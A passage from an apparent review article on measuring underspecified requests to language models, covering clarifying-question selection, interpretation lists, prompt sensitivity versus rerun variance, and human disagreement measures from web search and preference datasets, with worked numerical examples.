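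*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses simulated replies to choose between clarifying questions. Five different language models answer the request, and the entropy of their grouped answers is the starting value. A simulated user then replies to each candidate question, and the five models answer the request again after seeing that reply. The question's information gain is the resulting drop in entropy.

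In the summary example, suppose the answers follow the users' wishes and the assistant asks who will read the summary. The reply "lay readers" reduces the uncertainty from 1.85 bits to 0.92, a gain of 0.93 bits, and the reply "experts" reduces it to 0.99, a gain of 0.86. Weighted by how many users would give each reply, the average gain is 0.88 bits, which is the mutual information between the intended reader and the answer. CLAIM simulates only one reply per question, so it gets one of the two values rather than the average. A single gain can be negative if the reply reveals an unusual situation in which the answer is more uncertain than before.

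Five answers also give a coarse measure. If one model's answer differs from the other four, the entropy is 0.72 bits, or 0.50 with natural logarithms. CLAIM's threshold for considering a question is 0.45, so any disagreement exceeds it.

Yang and colleagues used these scores to label training data for a model with 8 billion parameters. When they did not use information gain (the drop in entropy) to select the questions, the share of the trained model's questions that addressed the right missing detail fell from 55.2% to 43.1% on one test set, and by similar or larger amounts on two others. This is good evidence that information gain helps to choose a question, but the evidence that entropy shows when to ask one is weaker. On CLAMBER, a general benchmark for clarification, a model trained on labels from entropy alone decided correctly whether to ask 48.6% of the time. Combining entropy with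 a language model's judgement of whether the request was complete raised this to 62.0%.

### Dividing the bits among phrases

A user can't tell from a single score which words in a request to change. Lee, Yoon and Lee's method, ShaQ, finds the ambiguous phrases in the request and writes possible meanings for each. It then collects answers under every combination of meanings and divides the mutual information among the phrases.

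The division is difficult because phrases interact. One of their examples describes a man in a suit walking into "the bank" and asks whether he went to deposit something. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial one or the side of a river. Suppose all these meanings are equally likely and independent, and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial bank. The chance of "yes" is then one in four, so the answer has 0.81 bits of entropy. Finding out who the man is removes 0.31 bits on average, and then finding out which bank it is removes the remaining 0.5. In the opposite order, the bank accounts for 0.31 bits and the man for 0.5.

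Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the uncertainty between the phrases by averaging each phrase's contribution over every order in which the phrases could be clarified. Each phrase here gets about 0.41 bits, half of the 0.81-bit total. A simpler rule would credit each phrase with the uncertainty it removes once everything else is clear. Each phrase would then get 0.5 bits, and the sum of 1 bit would exceed the actual total.

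ShaQ assumes independence, which is a problem in this example because one of the four combinations, a bank robber walking to a river, is unlikely. If we drop that combination and weight the other three equally, the entropy rises from 0.81 to 0.92 bits.

On AmbiEnt, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other, ShaQ ranked ambiguous inputs above unambiguous ones 77.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Hou and colleagues' method. On AmbigQA, ShaQ scored higher with GPT-4 (65.8% to 60.7%) but slightly lower when GPT-5.4-mini gave the answers (63.6% to 64.6%). The improvement most likely comes from locating the ambiguous phrases before clarifying them. The Shapley values can't explain it, because they always add up to the mutual information that Hou and colleagues already used.

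To test whether dividing the uncertainty among phrases is useful, Lee, Yoon and Lee had a language model play a user who rewrites ambiguous questions. Guided by ShaQ's scores for each phrase, the user changed 5.5 words, and the average entropy of the answers fell from 0.375 to 0.337. With a single semantic entropy score, the user changed 6.5 words and the entropy fell to 0.342. The saving in effort is modest and the difference in entropy is negligible. Their medical examples are more encouraging. In a simulated interview between a doctor and a patient, ShaQ flagged "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor then asked whether there was blood in it. But these are selected examples and don't show how often ShaQ flags the wrong phrase.

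### Where the weights come from

Calculating the mutual information requires a probability for each interpretation. Hou and colleagues take these from the clarifying model's own output distribution, so interpretations the model writes more often count for more. These probabilities need not match how many users want each interpretation. If one company's users are mostly experts and another's are mostly lay readers, the same model will produce the same list, answers and score for the same request at both.

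Zhang and Choi say it is intractable to collect the true distribution of users' intents, which changes with time, place and personal preference. When they weighted every interpretation of an ambiguous question equally, GPT-3 answered 22.7% correctly without clarification, and clarification added 18.1 points. When they instead used the original answer recorded for each question as a sample of what people mean, GPT-3 answered 51.8% correctly without clarification, and clarification added only 10.0 points. The measured gain from clarification was therefore almost twice as large with equal weights. The recorded answers only approximate what users wanted, since they came from annotators rather than the people who typed the questions.

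### Missing and invented interpretations

If the list for "Summarise this report" leaves out both lay versions, the between-part falls from 1.85 to 0.99 bits. If the list instead includes a fifth version that nobody wants, and all five get equal weight, it rises to 2.32 bits.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, measured how complete a model's lists of interpretations are for questions that must be turned into SQL, a language for querying databases. For example, "Return the rating of each hotel" could refer to stars, guest reviews or both. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to list every interpretation of each question, and had a second model turn each interpretation into a query. The queries covered at least one valid interpretation for about 82% of questions on each of two benchmarks, but covered every valid interpretation for only 26.0% of questions on AmbiQT and 16.9%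 on Ambrosia. Asking the model to correct its own list made coverage worse. A model trained to add missing interpretations raised full coverage to 53.2% on AmbiQT, the benchmark it was trained on, but only to 18.8% on Ambrosia. Some of the failures came from the query-writing model, since even human-written interpretations led to full coverage for only 49.0% of Ambrosia questions.

Newer models do better. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, corrected the annotations for 100 ambiguous questions, nearly all from AmbigQA. For each model, they kept the answers it gave reliably when a human-written clarification spelled out the interpretation. They then checked how many of these answers the model found from the original question, and how many of its proposed answers were among them.

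| Method | Qwen3-30B: found / valid | GPT-5.4-mini: found / valid | GPT-5.5: found / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 50 times | 69.2% / 54.4% | 67.4% / 66.6% | 58.0% / 84.2% |
| List the possible answers once | 80.0% / 39.9% | 74.6% / 60.3% | 68.6% / 79.2% |
| Clarify, then answer (Hou and colleagues) | 74.7% / 54.6% | 75.8% / 69.1% | 84.8% / 78.5% |
| List, then check each answer | 73.7% / 72.8% | 75.5% / 81.9% | 67.6% / 80.9% |

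The last row is Tang and colleagues' own method, CircleClar. The model lists possible answers six times, writes a clarified question for each answer and answers that question ten times. An answer stays on the list if the model gives it again at least 60% of the time. This check removes many invented answers from the smaller models' lists, but it can't add missing answers or catch errors that the model repeats consistently. Hou and colleagues' row is flattering, because Tang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave that method its best results for each model.

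A further test in the same study used only ambiguous questions, and the task was to detect whether the model could give at least two of the answers. For example, someone asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* might mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one, but a model might be able to name the actor for only one of them. Most of the older methods, including Hou and colleagues' method and Zhang and Choi's simulated replies, did little better than chance. A method could do poorly on this test and still be good at detecting ambiguous questions.

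### Does the list escape semantic collapse?

A model that always writes a short expert summary has a semantic entropy of zero, but if it can list all four kinds of summary and write each on request, the between-part is 1.85 bits. Listing can therefore reveal interpretations that semantic collapse hides. Tang and colleagues found this with GPT-5.5, where one list contained more of the answers the model knew than 50 separate attempts did. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also found that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked about it, but answer it without saying so in ordinary use.

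A model's internal activity may also reflect ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) trained simple classifiers on the activity inside three small models as they read a question. The classifiers separated ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones with 91% to 95% accuracy. However, the clear questions were ambiguous ones rewritten with added details, so the classifiers may have partly learned to spot those details. This may explain why the similar classifier did less well in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' test, which didn't pair questions with their own rewrites.

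However, the list can also collapse. Saparina and Lapata found that models mostly list the interpretations they already favor. Even GPT-5.5's single list missed 31% of the answers it could give when someone else spelled out the interpretation. When the same model writes both the list and the answers, both have the same gaps. A model that has no information about the 1967 *Jungle Book* is unlikely to list it, and its answers won't reveal the omission.

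Using a different model to list the interpretations helps only if the two models miss different ones. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) examined 79 database questions for which two people had confirmed a second valid interpretation. On 17 of them, all four models chose the interpretation that the benchmark counts as wrong. A measure based on disagreement between models, like CLAIM's, would have scored all 17 as clear.

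## Does sensitivity to wording reveal missing information?

Researchers can also test a request by rewording it. "Summarise this report" and "Please give me a summary of this report" ask for the same thing, so if a model reliably answers them with different kinds of summary, its choice depends on something other than what the user asked for. This should be more likely when the request leaves the choice open. A request for a short summary for experts specifies the length and the readers, however the user phrases it. Without those details, small differences in wording could affect which readers the model writes for.

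Prompt sensitivity measures how much the output or score changes under this kind of rewording. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, uses a separate term, "specification fragility", for failures caused by an incomplete or ambiguous task description. Prompt sensitivity can measure underspecification only if the two are correlated.

### How researchers compute it

The researcher writes several versions of a prompt that differ only in wording, gives each one to the model with the same content, and compares the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the versions to share the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise a change in score might come from another difference, such as asking for a letter in one version and a sentence in another.

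Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, use a measure based on scores, the standard deviation of accuracy across *n* wordings:

S = StdDev(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ)

Here Aᵢ is the model's accuracy on a whole benchmark with wording *i*. They also count the questions on which the model is right under every wording or wrong under every wording. Subtracting that share from one gives a measure based on individual answers:

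F = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ_q 1[c_q1 = c_q2 = … = c_qn]

*N* is the number of questions, and c_qi indicates whether the answer to question *q* under wording *i* was right. The bracket equals 1 if c_qi is the same under all the wordings and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of questions answered correctly under some wordings but not others.

S can miss changes that F picks up. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with one wording, and only the second with another. Accuracy is 50% both times, so S is zero, but F is 100%. Hua and colleagues found a milder case with Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy varied little across twelve wordings, but people who checked the answers to 50 of the questions found that the result changed between wordings on 48% of them.

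Neither formula works for a new request, because both require the right answers. For a single request, the researcher can instead compute D, the share of pairs of wordings that get different answers. Computing D requires a rule for deciding whether two answers are equivalent, so it's as hard to apply to summaries as resampling is.

### Comparing rewording with rerunning

A model's answers can also differ when the wording stays the same. Suppose that, however the user phrases the summary request, a model writes a short expert summary 60% of the time, a long expert one 30% of the time and a short lay one 10% of the time. Answers to two different wordings will then differ 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²). This looks like high sensitivity, but two answers to identical wording differ just as often. The effect of the wording is the difference between the two rates:

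Excess sensitivity = D(different wordings) − D(same wording)

The excess is zero in this case. If a second wording reversed the shares of short expert and short lay summaries, answers to the two wordings would differ 79% of the time, and the excess would be 25 percentage points.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, show how large the rerun variation can be. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Differences between identical runs accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many ideas the model gave. The choice of prompt explained only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, an eighth as much as rerunning did. A researcher who ran each prompt once could easily mistake this noise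 for an effect of wording. (The prompts weren't all paraphrases. Some added an example or told the model to adopt a creative persona, so the effect of pure rewording may be smaller still.)

Some studies report variation across reruns as well as across wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) computes one standard deviation over ten reruns of a single wording and another over 30 wordings. Many other studies set the temperature to zero and run each wording once, which removes most of the rerun noise but can exaggerate small effects. If a rewording lowers the probability of one answer from 51% to 49%, the model's most likely answer flips, although its behavior at ordinary temperatures would hardly change.

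### Prompts with and without instructions

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether missing information makes models more sensitive to wording. They used five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Three of their seven datasets involved sorting texts by sentiment, news topic or emotion, and the other four were sets of multiple-choice questions. For each dataset, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave full instructions. One minimal prompt for sentiment puts "All in all, the film was" after a review and leaves the model to continue. The full prompts ask for the sentiment and give "negative" and "positive" as the only options.

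On the multiple-choice questions, the average spread in accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points across the minimal prompts, but only 2 to 3 points across the full ones. The instructions raised average accuracy by about 3 points, so their main benefit was making accuracy more consistent across prompts.

Instructions didn't always help. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, all the models did worse with full instructions than with minimal prompts. Two of them, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, also did worse on other text-sorting tasks, and in several cases the spread increased. This happened mostly with the base versions, which have no training in following instructions. The most consistent remedy was adding two solved examples per category, which reduced the spread even for prompts with full instructions. Some sensitivity had therefore remained after the prompt stated the task and the possible answers.

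The minimal prompts also vary more in form, which weakens the comparison. For two of the multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, all ten full prompts end with "Answer:", but only two of the minimal ones do. The others end with phrases such as "It is" or "Everything points to", or with the question itself. Pecher and colleagues took the option letter most likely to come next as the model's answer, but after "It is", an ordinary word is a more natural continuation than the letter B. With minimal prompts, the probabilities of the labels ranged from about 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹, so the scoring often compared options that the model was very unlikely to write. Some of the extra spread would probably remain if all the prompts contained the same information but kept their different endings.

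Pecher and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the right answer from the models' internal activity. On the multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, and their accuracy varied more. The shortage of instructions therefore seems to affect more than the letter the model answers with, although the different endings could also affect the internal activity.

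Even if the whole effect is real, it involves an unusual kind of missing information. A person who reads a question, four options and the words "The best answer seems to be" knows what to do and lacks only the format for the reply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about requests that leave out a preference, such as who will read a summary.

### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

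Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 requirements that a developer might have for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. A travel assistant, for example, should mention visa rules. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and automatic checks tested the outputs for all 20. Some checks were scripts and others used a language model, which agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

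The three models in the main test, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, often met requirements that the prompt had left out. In 41.1% of the cases where a prompt omitted a requirement, the model still met it in at least 98% of its outputs. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

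The models also met omitted requirements less consistently than stated ones. The rate at which they met an omitted requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with each other, the gap widened, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points for omitted requirements and less than 1 point for stated ones.

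Updating the model caused similar problems. After an update, the rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share of stated requirements that fell that much. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang, Shi and colleagues conclude that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to perform worse when the model or the prompt changes.

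However, their prompts differed in which other requirements they stated, so they were not paraphrases of each other. A request to cover transport might well lead a model to mention visas too. An update changes the model but not the wording. The experiment is good evidence that a model's handling of an omitted detail depends on things the user didn't intend as instructions, but it doesn't show how much rewording alone changes that handling.

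The 41.1% is also a problem for detecting omissions through sensitivity. As with semantic collapse, sensitivity doesn't reveal an omission if the model almost always does the same thing. For example, models often open code explanations with a high-level summary unasked. Some developers may not want one, but they couldn't learn from a low sensitivity score that they needed to say so.

Adding requirements can itself cause failures. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o averaged only 85.0% when the prompt stated 19. A developer who keeps adding details may never get the outputs to stop varying.

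### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the templates labeled the options with letters or numbers and asked for replies in various forms. Scoring usually compares the probabilities of the possible answers for multiple-choice questions, and often looks for matching text for open questions. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with using a language model to judge whether each reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

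On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. Llama-2's also fell, from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and since that model dates from 2023, the drop can't be explained by newer models being sturdier. On a mathematics benchmark whose usual scoring already recognizes equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. The equivalence rule therefore affects sensitivity as much as it affects semantic entropy. A scorer that treats "Option 2" and "B" as different answers will record a change when nothing has changed for the user.

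This criticism applies to Pecher and colleagues' main results, which rely on the probabilities of label tokens. Their second method searched the model's text for a label and gave credit only if it found exactly one. With minimal prompts, the models often continued the film review instead of labelling it, and accuracy was frequently no better than chance. A judge might have accepted "the film was wonderful" as a positive verdict, so the spread of 20 to 30 points on multiple-choice questions could also shrink under more flexible scoring.

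But Hua and colleagues didn't test whether missing information raises sensitivity. All their multiple-choice templates told the model to choose one of the options, so they resemble Pecher and colleagues' full prompts, which also produced a small spread. Hua and colleagues found a much larger spread with rigid scoring, probably because their answer formats varied, whereas Pecher and colleagues' full prompts for multiple-choice questions all asked for a letter. The criticism applies less to the evidence from Yang, Shi and colleagues, because they checked whether each output met a requirement instead of looking for one fixed answer.

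### Causes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models for the causes of sensitivity to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner". Trivial changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", made most of the important contributions more than double, fall by over half or change sign, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

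Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Including solved examples in the prompt also lowered sensitivity, as Pecher and colleagues found too. A request can therefore get a lower score on a larger model even though it leaves out the same amount of information.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. One might expect a model to bring such prompts closer together as it processes them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between their internal representations instead grew from almost zero to about 70. A standard approximation links this distance to the output:

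|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖

The left side is the change in the log probability of the next token. On the right, ‖Δh‖ is the distance between the two representations, and ‖∇ log π‖ is how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the representation. A large distance allows a large change in the output but doesn't guarantee one. Liu and Chu therefore made the two representations identical at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell consistently. This is unsurprising, since the later layers then had less information that differed between the prompts, but it confirms that the drift affects the answers. Most of their tests used multiple-choice questions, and every version of the prompt kept the question and options, so the drift can occur without missing information.

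### Two claims about sensitivity

The results of Pecher and colleagues and of Yang, Shi and colleagues support the claim that missing information raises sensitivity, with the reservations above. To conclude that sensitivity measures missing information, we would also need to know that high sensitivity comes mainly from missing information and that requests which leave more unspecified get higher scores.

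Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide the best evidence against the second claim. They changed benchmark questions by adding typos, spaces, irrelevant phrases and paraphrases, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models. In a check of samples from each benchmark, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the information needed to answer them. Yet the changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were right. The calculation splits that variance into two parts:

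Var(*Y*) = V_item + V_prompt

*Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V_item comes from some questions being harder than others, and V_prompt comes from the model answering the same question correctly under some wordings but not others. V_prompt is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) over all questions, where *r* is the share of wordings under which the model gets a question right.

Rewording can explain half of the variance even when it affects very few questions. Suppose a model always gets 98 out of 100 questions right and gets the other two right under half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.0099, and V_prompt is 0.005, or about half. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so V_prompt includes any random variation between runs of the same prompt, and they describe it as an upper bound.

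The type of rewording also greatly affects measured sensitivity. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Two researchers could therefore give the same complete question very different sensitivity scores if only one of them included typos.

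A made-up example shows why the first claim doesn't imply the second. Suppose that 30 out of 100 requests are underspecified, and that rewording changes the answers to 60% of these but to only 30% of the complete ones. Missing information then doubles the chance that a request is sensitive:

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified requests | 18 | 12 | 30 |
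| Complete requests | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

But 21 of the 39 sensitive requests are complete. If an assistant asked a clarifying question whenever rewording changed its answer, more than half of its questions would be unnecessary, and it would still miss 12 of the 30 underspecified requests.

Sensitivity can rise when the user supplies more information. A model that answers every rewording of "Summarise this report" with a short summary for experts has a sensitivity of zero. If the user adds "keep it short", the request is more specific. But for some wordings, the model may now treat "short" as a hint that the reader isn't an expert and write for lay readers instead, which raises its sensitivity.

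## What does disagreement about the best answer measure?

Repeated answers, lists of interpretations and reworded prompts show what a model does with a request. Researchers can instead ask people which answer they want. People can disagree about a request even if every model answers it the same way, so semantic collapse doesn't hide their disagreement. In the summary example, two users chosen at random want different kinds of summary 70% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared shares of users who want each kind). If every user wanted the same kind, the figure would be zero.

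Web search researchers began measuring this kind of disagreement long before chat assistants were common, because search queries are short and leave a lot unspecified.

### One ranking for everyone

Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked 125 Microsoft employees to rate about 40 search results for queries such as "cancer" and "slr digital camera". They rated each result as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to what they personally would want. The researchers used these ratings to work out the best order of results for each person and the best single order for a group. The potential for personalization is the difference in quality between the two.

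They measured quality with discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit to good results near the top of the list:

DCG = G₁ + Σ Gᵢ / log₂ *i* (for *i* = 2, 3, …)

Gᵢ is 2 if the result in position *i* is highly relevant, 1 if it is relevant and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the score of a person's ideal order gives that order a value of 1, so scores for different people can be averaged.

In one of their examples, two people rated results for "slr digital camera". Person A found four pages relevant, while Person B found one highly relevant and two relevant. The best shared list starts with the page that has the highest combined rating:

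| Position in shared list | Divide rating by | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of shared list | | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Score of ideal order | | 3.13 | 3.63 |
| Shared ÷ ideal | | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The shared list averages 0.97, so the potential for personalization is 0.03. The two people wanted somewhat different pages, but one list served both of them well.

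Potential for personalization handles open-ended requests better than resampling does. Someone who would be happy with any of the results rates them all as relevant, so every order gets the same score for that person. If everyone feels this way about a query, its potential for personalization is zero, however many good results there are.

The gap grows as more people join the group, but at a slowing rate, so two queries are comparable only if equally large groups rated them. *Beyond the Commons* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz), an earlier study with 15 participants, examined five queries with at least six raters each. It found that the best shared order would score 23% higher than the search engine's own order, and individual orders would score 38% higher than the search engine's. *The Potential for Personalization in Web Search* (Dumais, 2016) gives 46% and 70% for the later study. Individual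 orders therefore beat the best shared order by about 12% in the first study and 16% in the second. The rest of the possible improvement would come from ranking results better for the group as a whole, which has nothing to do with underspecified queries.

Even the 12% and 16% may be too high, because the method treats every rating as an accurate record of what the person wants. If people rate carelessly, their "ideal" orders will differ at random and the gap will widen. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, cites an experiment in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. A fairer estimate would subtract the gap between two sets of ratings from the same person, just as a test of rewording needs a comparison with rerunning.

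Three participants in the earlier study described their goals for the query "Microsoft" in nearly the same words, such as "information about microsoft, the company". Of the 50 results, 31 seemed relevant to at least one of them, but two or more of them gave the same rating to only six of those. Their overall agreement was 62%, compared with an average of 56% for all queries that several people rated. Teevan and colleagues think the descriptions were too vague to capture what each person wanted. Careless rating could also have caused the disagreement.

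### What clicks can replace

A search company can't ask every user to rate 40 results, but it does record what they click. Click entropy applies the entropy formula to these records, where *p* is the share of a query's clicks that go to a given result. If everyone clicks the same link, click entropy is zero.

Wang and Agichtein (2010), in *Query Ambiguity Revisited*, showed that this score confuses broad queries with ambiguous ones. They used a month of records from Microsoft's search engine. The query "people" is ambiguous, since some users wanted the magazine's site, some wanted Yahoo's people search and others wanted a bank called People's United. Its click entropy was 1.73. "Lyrics" scored higher, at 2.26, although its meaning is clear, because people who want song lyrics visit many different sites. (Wang and Agichtein don't give the base of their logarithm, so these figures may not be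 in bits.)

To fix this, they calculated the entropy of each user's own clicks and averaged it over users. Someone who searches for "people" usually wants one particular site, so this user entropy was only 0.007. For "lyrics" it was 0.317, because individual users clicked several sites. A query with high click entropy but low user entropy is probably ambiguous.

Adding user entropy helped a little in their tests. Three members of their lab labeled 150 queries, about 70 of them as either broad or ambiguous. The best classifier without user entropy sorted 68% of these 70 correctly, and the best one with it sorted 72%, a difference of about three queries.

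User entropy also doesn't provide an amount of underspecification. Subtracting it from the click entropy, much as Hou and colleagues separate the variation within versions of a request from the variation between them, still gives the clear query, "lyrics", a higher score (1.94) than "people" (1.72). The likely reason is that clicks understate how many results each user would accept, since most users stop after one or two.

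The order of the results also affects clicks. Teevan and colleagues found that people clicked the top two results far more than the relevance ratings justified, and that the potential for personalization was smaller when calculated from clicks than from ratings. In *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* (2008), Teevan, Dumais and Liebling report that people's behavior varies more when their ratings differ more, but that the quality of the results and the kind of task also affect this variation.

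### From a list of results to one answer

A search page can serve users who want different things, but an assistant usually gives one answer. Suppose each user wants only one of the four kinds of summary. If a page offered all four, with the most popular first, the average score by the formula above would be 0.88, which is 0.12 short of ideal. If an assistant wrote only a short summary for experts, it would satisfy 40% of users and fall 0.60 short. The users want the same things in both cases, so the potential for personalization depends on the format of the answer as well as the request.

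Studies of AI assistants usually show people two answers and ask which is better, so the amount of disagreement depends on which two answers they see. Suppose both answers are summaries for experts, one short and one long, and lay readers choose by length. Users would split 60 to 40, and two users picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, compared with 70% if they could choose from all four kinds of summary. If both answers are short summaries for experts, any disagreement is about something other than length or audience, such as accuracy or style. A model that always follows one interpretation will often produce such pairs, so semantic collapse can affect this measure after all.

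### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators choose the same label. Two annotators who pick between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, so researchers often report a chance-corrected score such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and Agichtein's labelers agreed on 85% of queries with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced about 35% agreement.

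Because Pₑ depends on how common each label is, the same raw agreement can give very different kappas. In this invented example, two annotators agree on 80% of cases and differ only in how often they prefer the first answer:

| How often each prefers the first answer | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

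If the first answer always comes from a much better model, most annotators will prefer it, and kappa may be low. Comparing two equally good models on the same requests could give a much higher kappa with the same raw agreement.

Raw disagreement is a better measure than kappa of how much users' wishes differ behind a single request, because kappa doesn't measure underspecification in that case. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users want four different summaries when they ask "Summarise this report". Two random users then agree 30% of the time. The agreement expected by chance from those shares is also 30%, so kappa is zero. If 95% of users wanted the same summary, both figures would be higher but still equal, and kappa would still be zero. Kappa is useful for checking labels, because it shows whether annotators' choices follow real differences between cases.

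### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of human judgments about AI answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

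The difference doesn't mean that MultiPref's requests are more underspecified. Its annotators compared the two answers directly, whereas HelpSteer2's gave each answer a separate score from 1 to 5. Larger groups of annotators are also more likely to split. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of preferring the same answer, three will split 27% of the time and four 34% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why the annotators might have disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

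| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

One underspecified task was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Underspecification was a cause in only about a fifth of the diverging pairs, which would be roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. By this count, using the share of diverging pairs to measure underspecification would overstate it several times over.

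But Zhang and colleagues count a task as underspecified only if both answers address distinct, valid interpretations. Disagreement about "Summarise this report" would probably be classified under length and technical level instead, although the request is underspecified if users care about either. Their 20% and 22% are best read as low estimates for the broader definition. The true figure is hard to determine because some disagreements about length come from a mild dislike of long answers rather than anything the user should have specified. Identifying the causes of disagreement also took some judgment. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each collection, their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 and 0.58.

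Errors are the clearest case of disagreement unrelated to the request. If one annotator notices a false statement in an answer and another misses it, they may prefer different answers even when the question is clear. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss the same problem in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They say that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by unclear instructions or by the annotators themselves. They add that annotators sometimes choose the same label while reading the text differently, so agreement can hide ambiguity.

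Disagreement between people may also disappear during training. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models, which score answers to help train an assistant to write the kind people prefer. These models favored one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on such scores could contribute to semantic collapse.

### Supplying the missing context

If people disagree because they don't know what the user wants, telling them should increase agreement. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this with queries from five collections used to evaluate language models. They first had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries, allowing more than one label for each:

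| Type of query | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 76.2% | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" |
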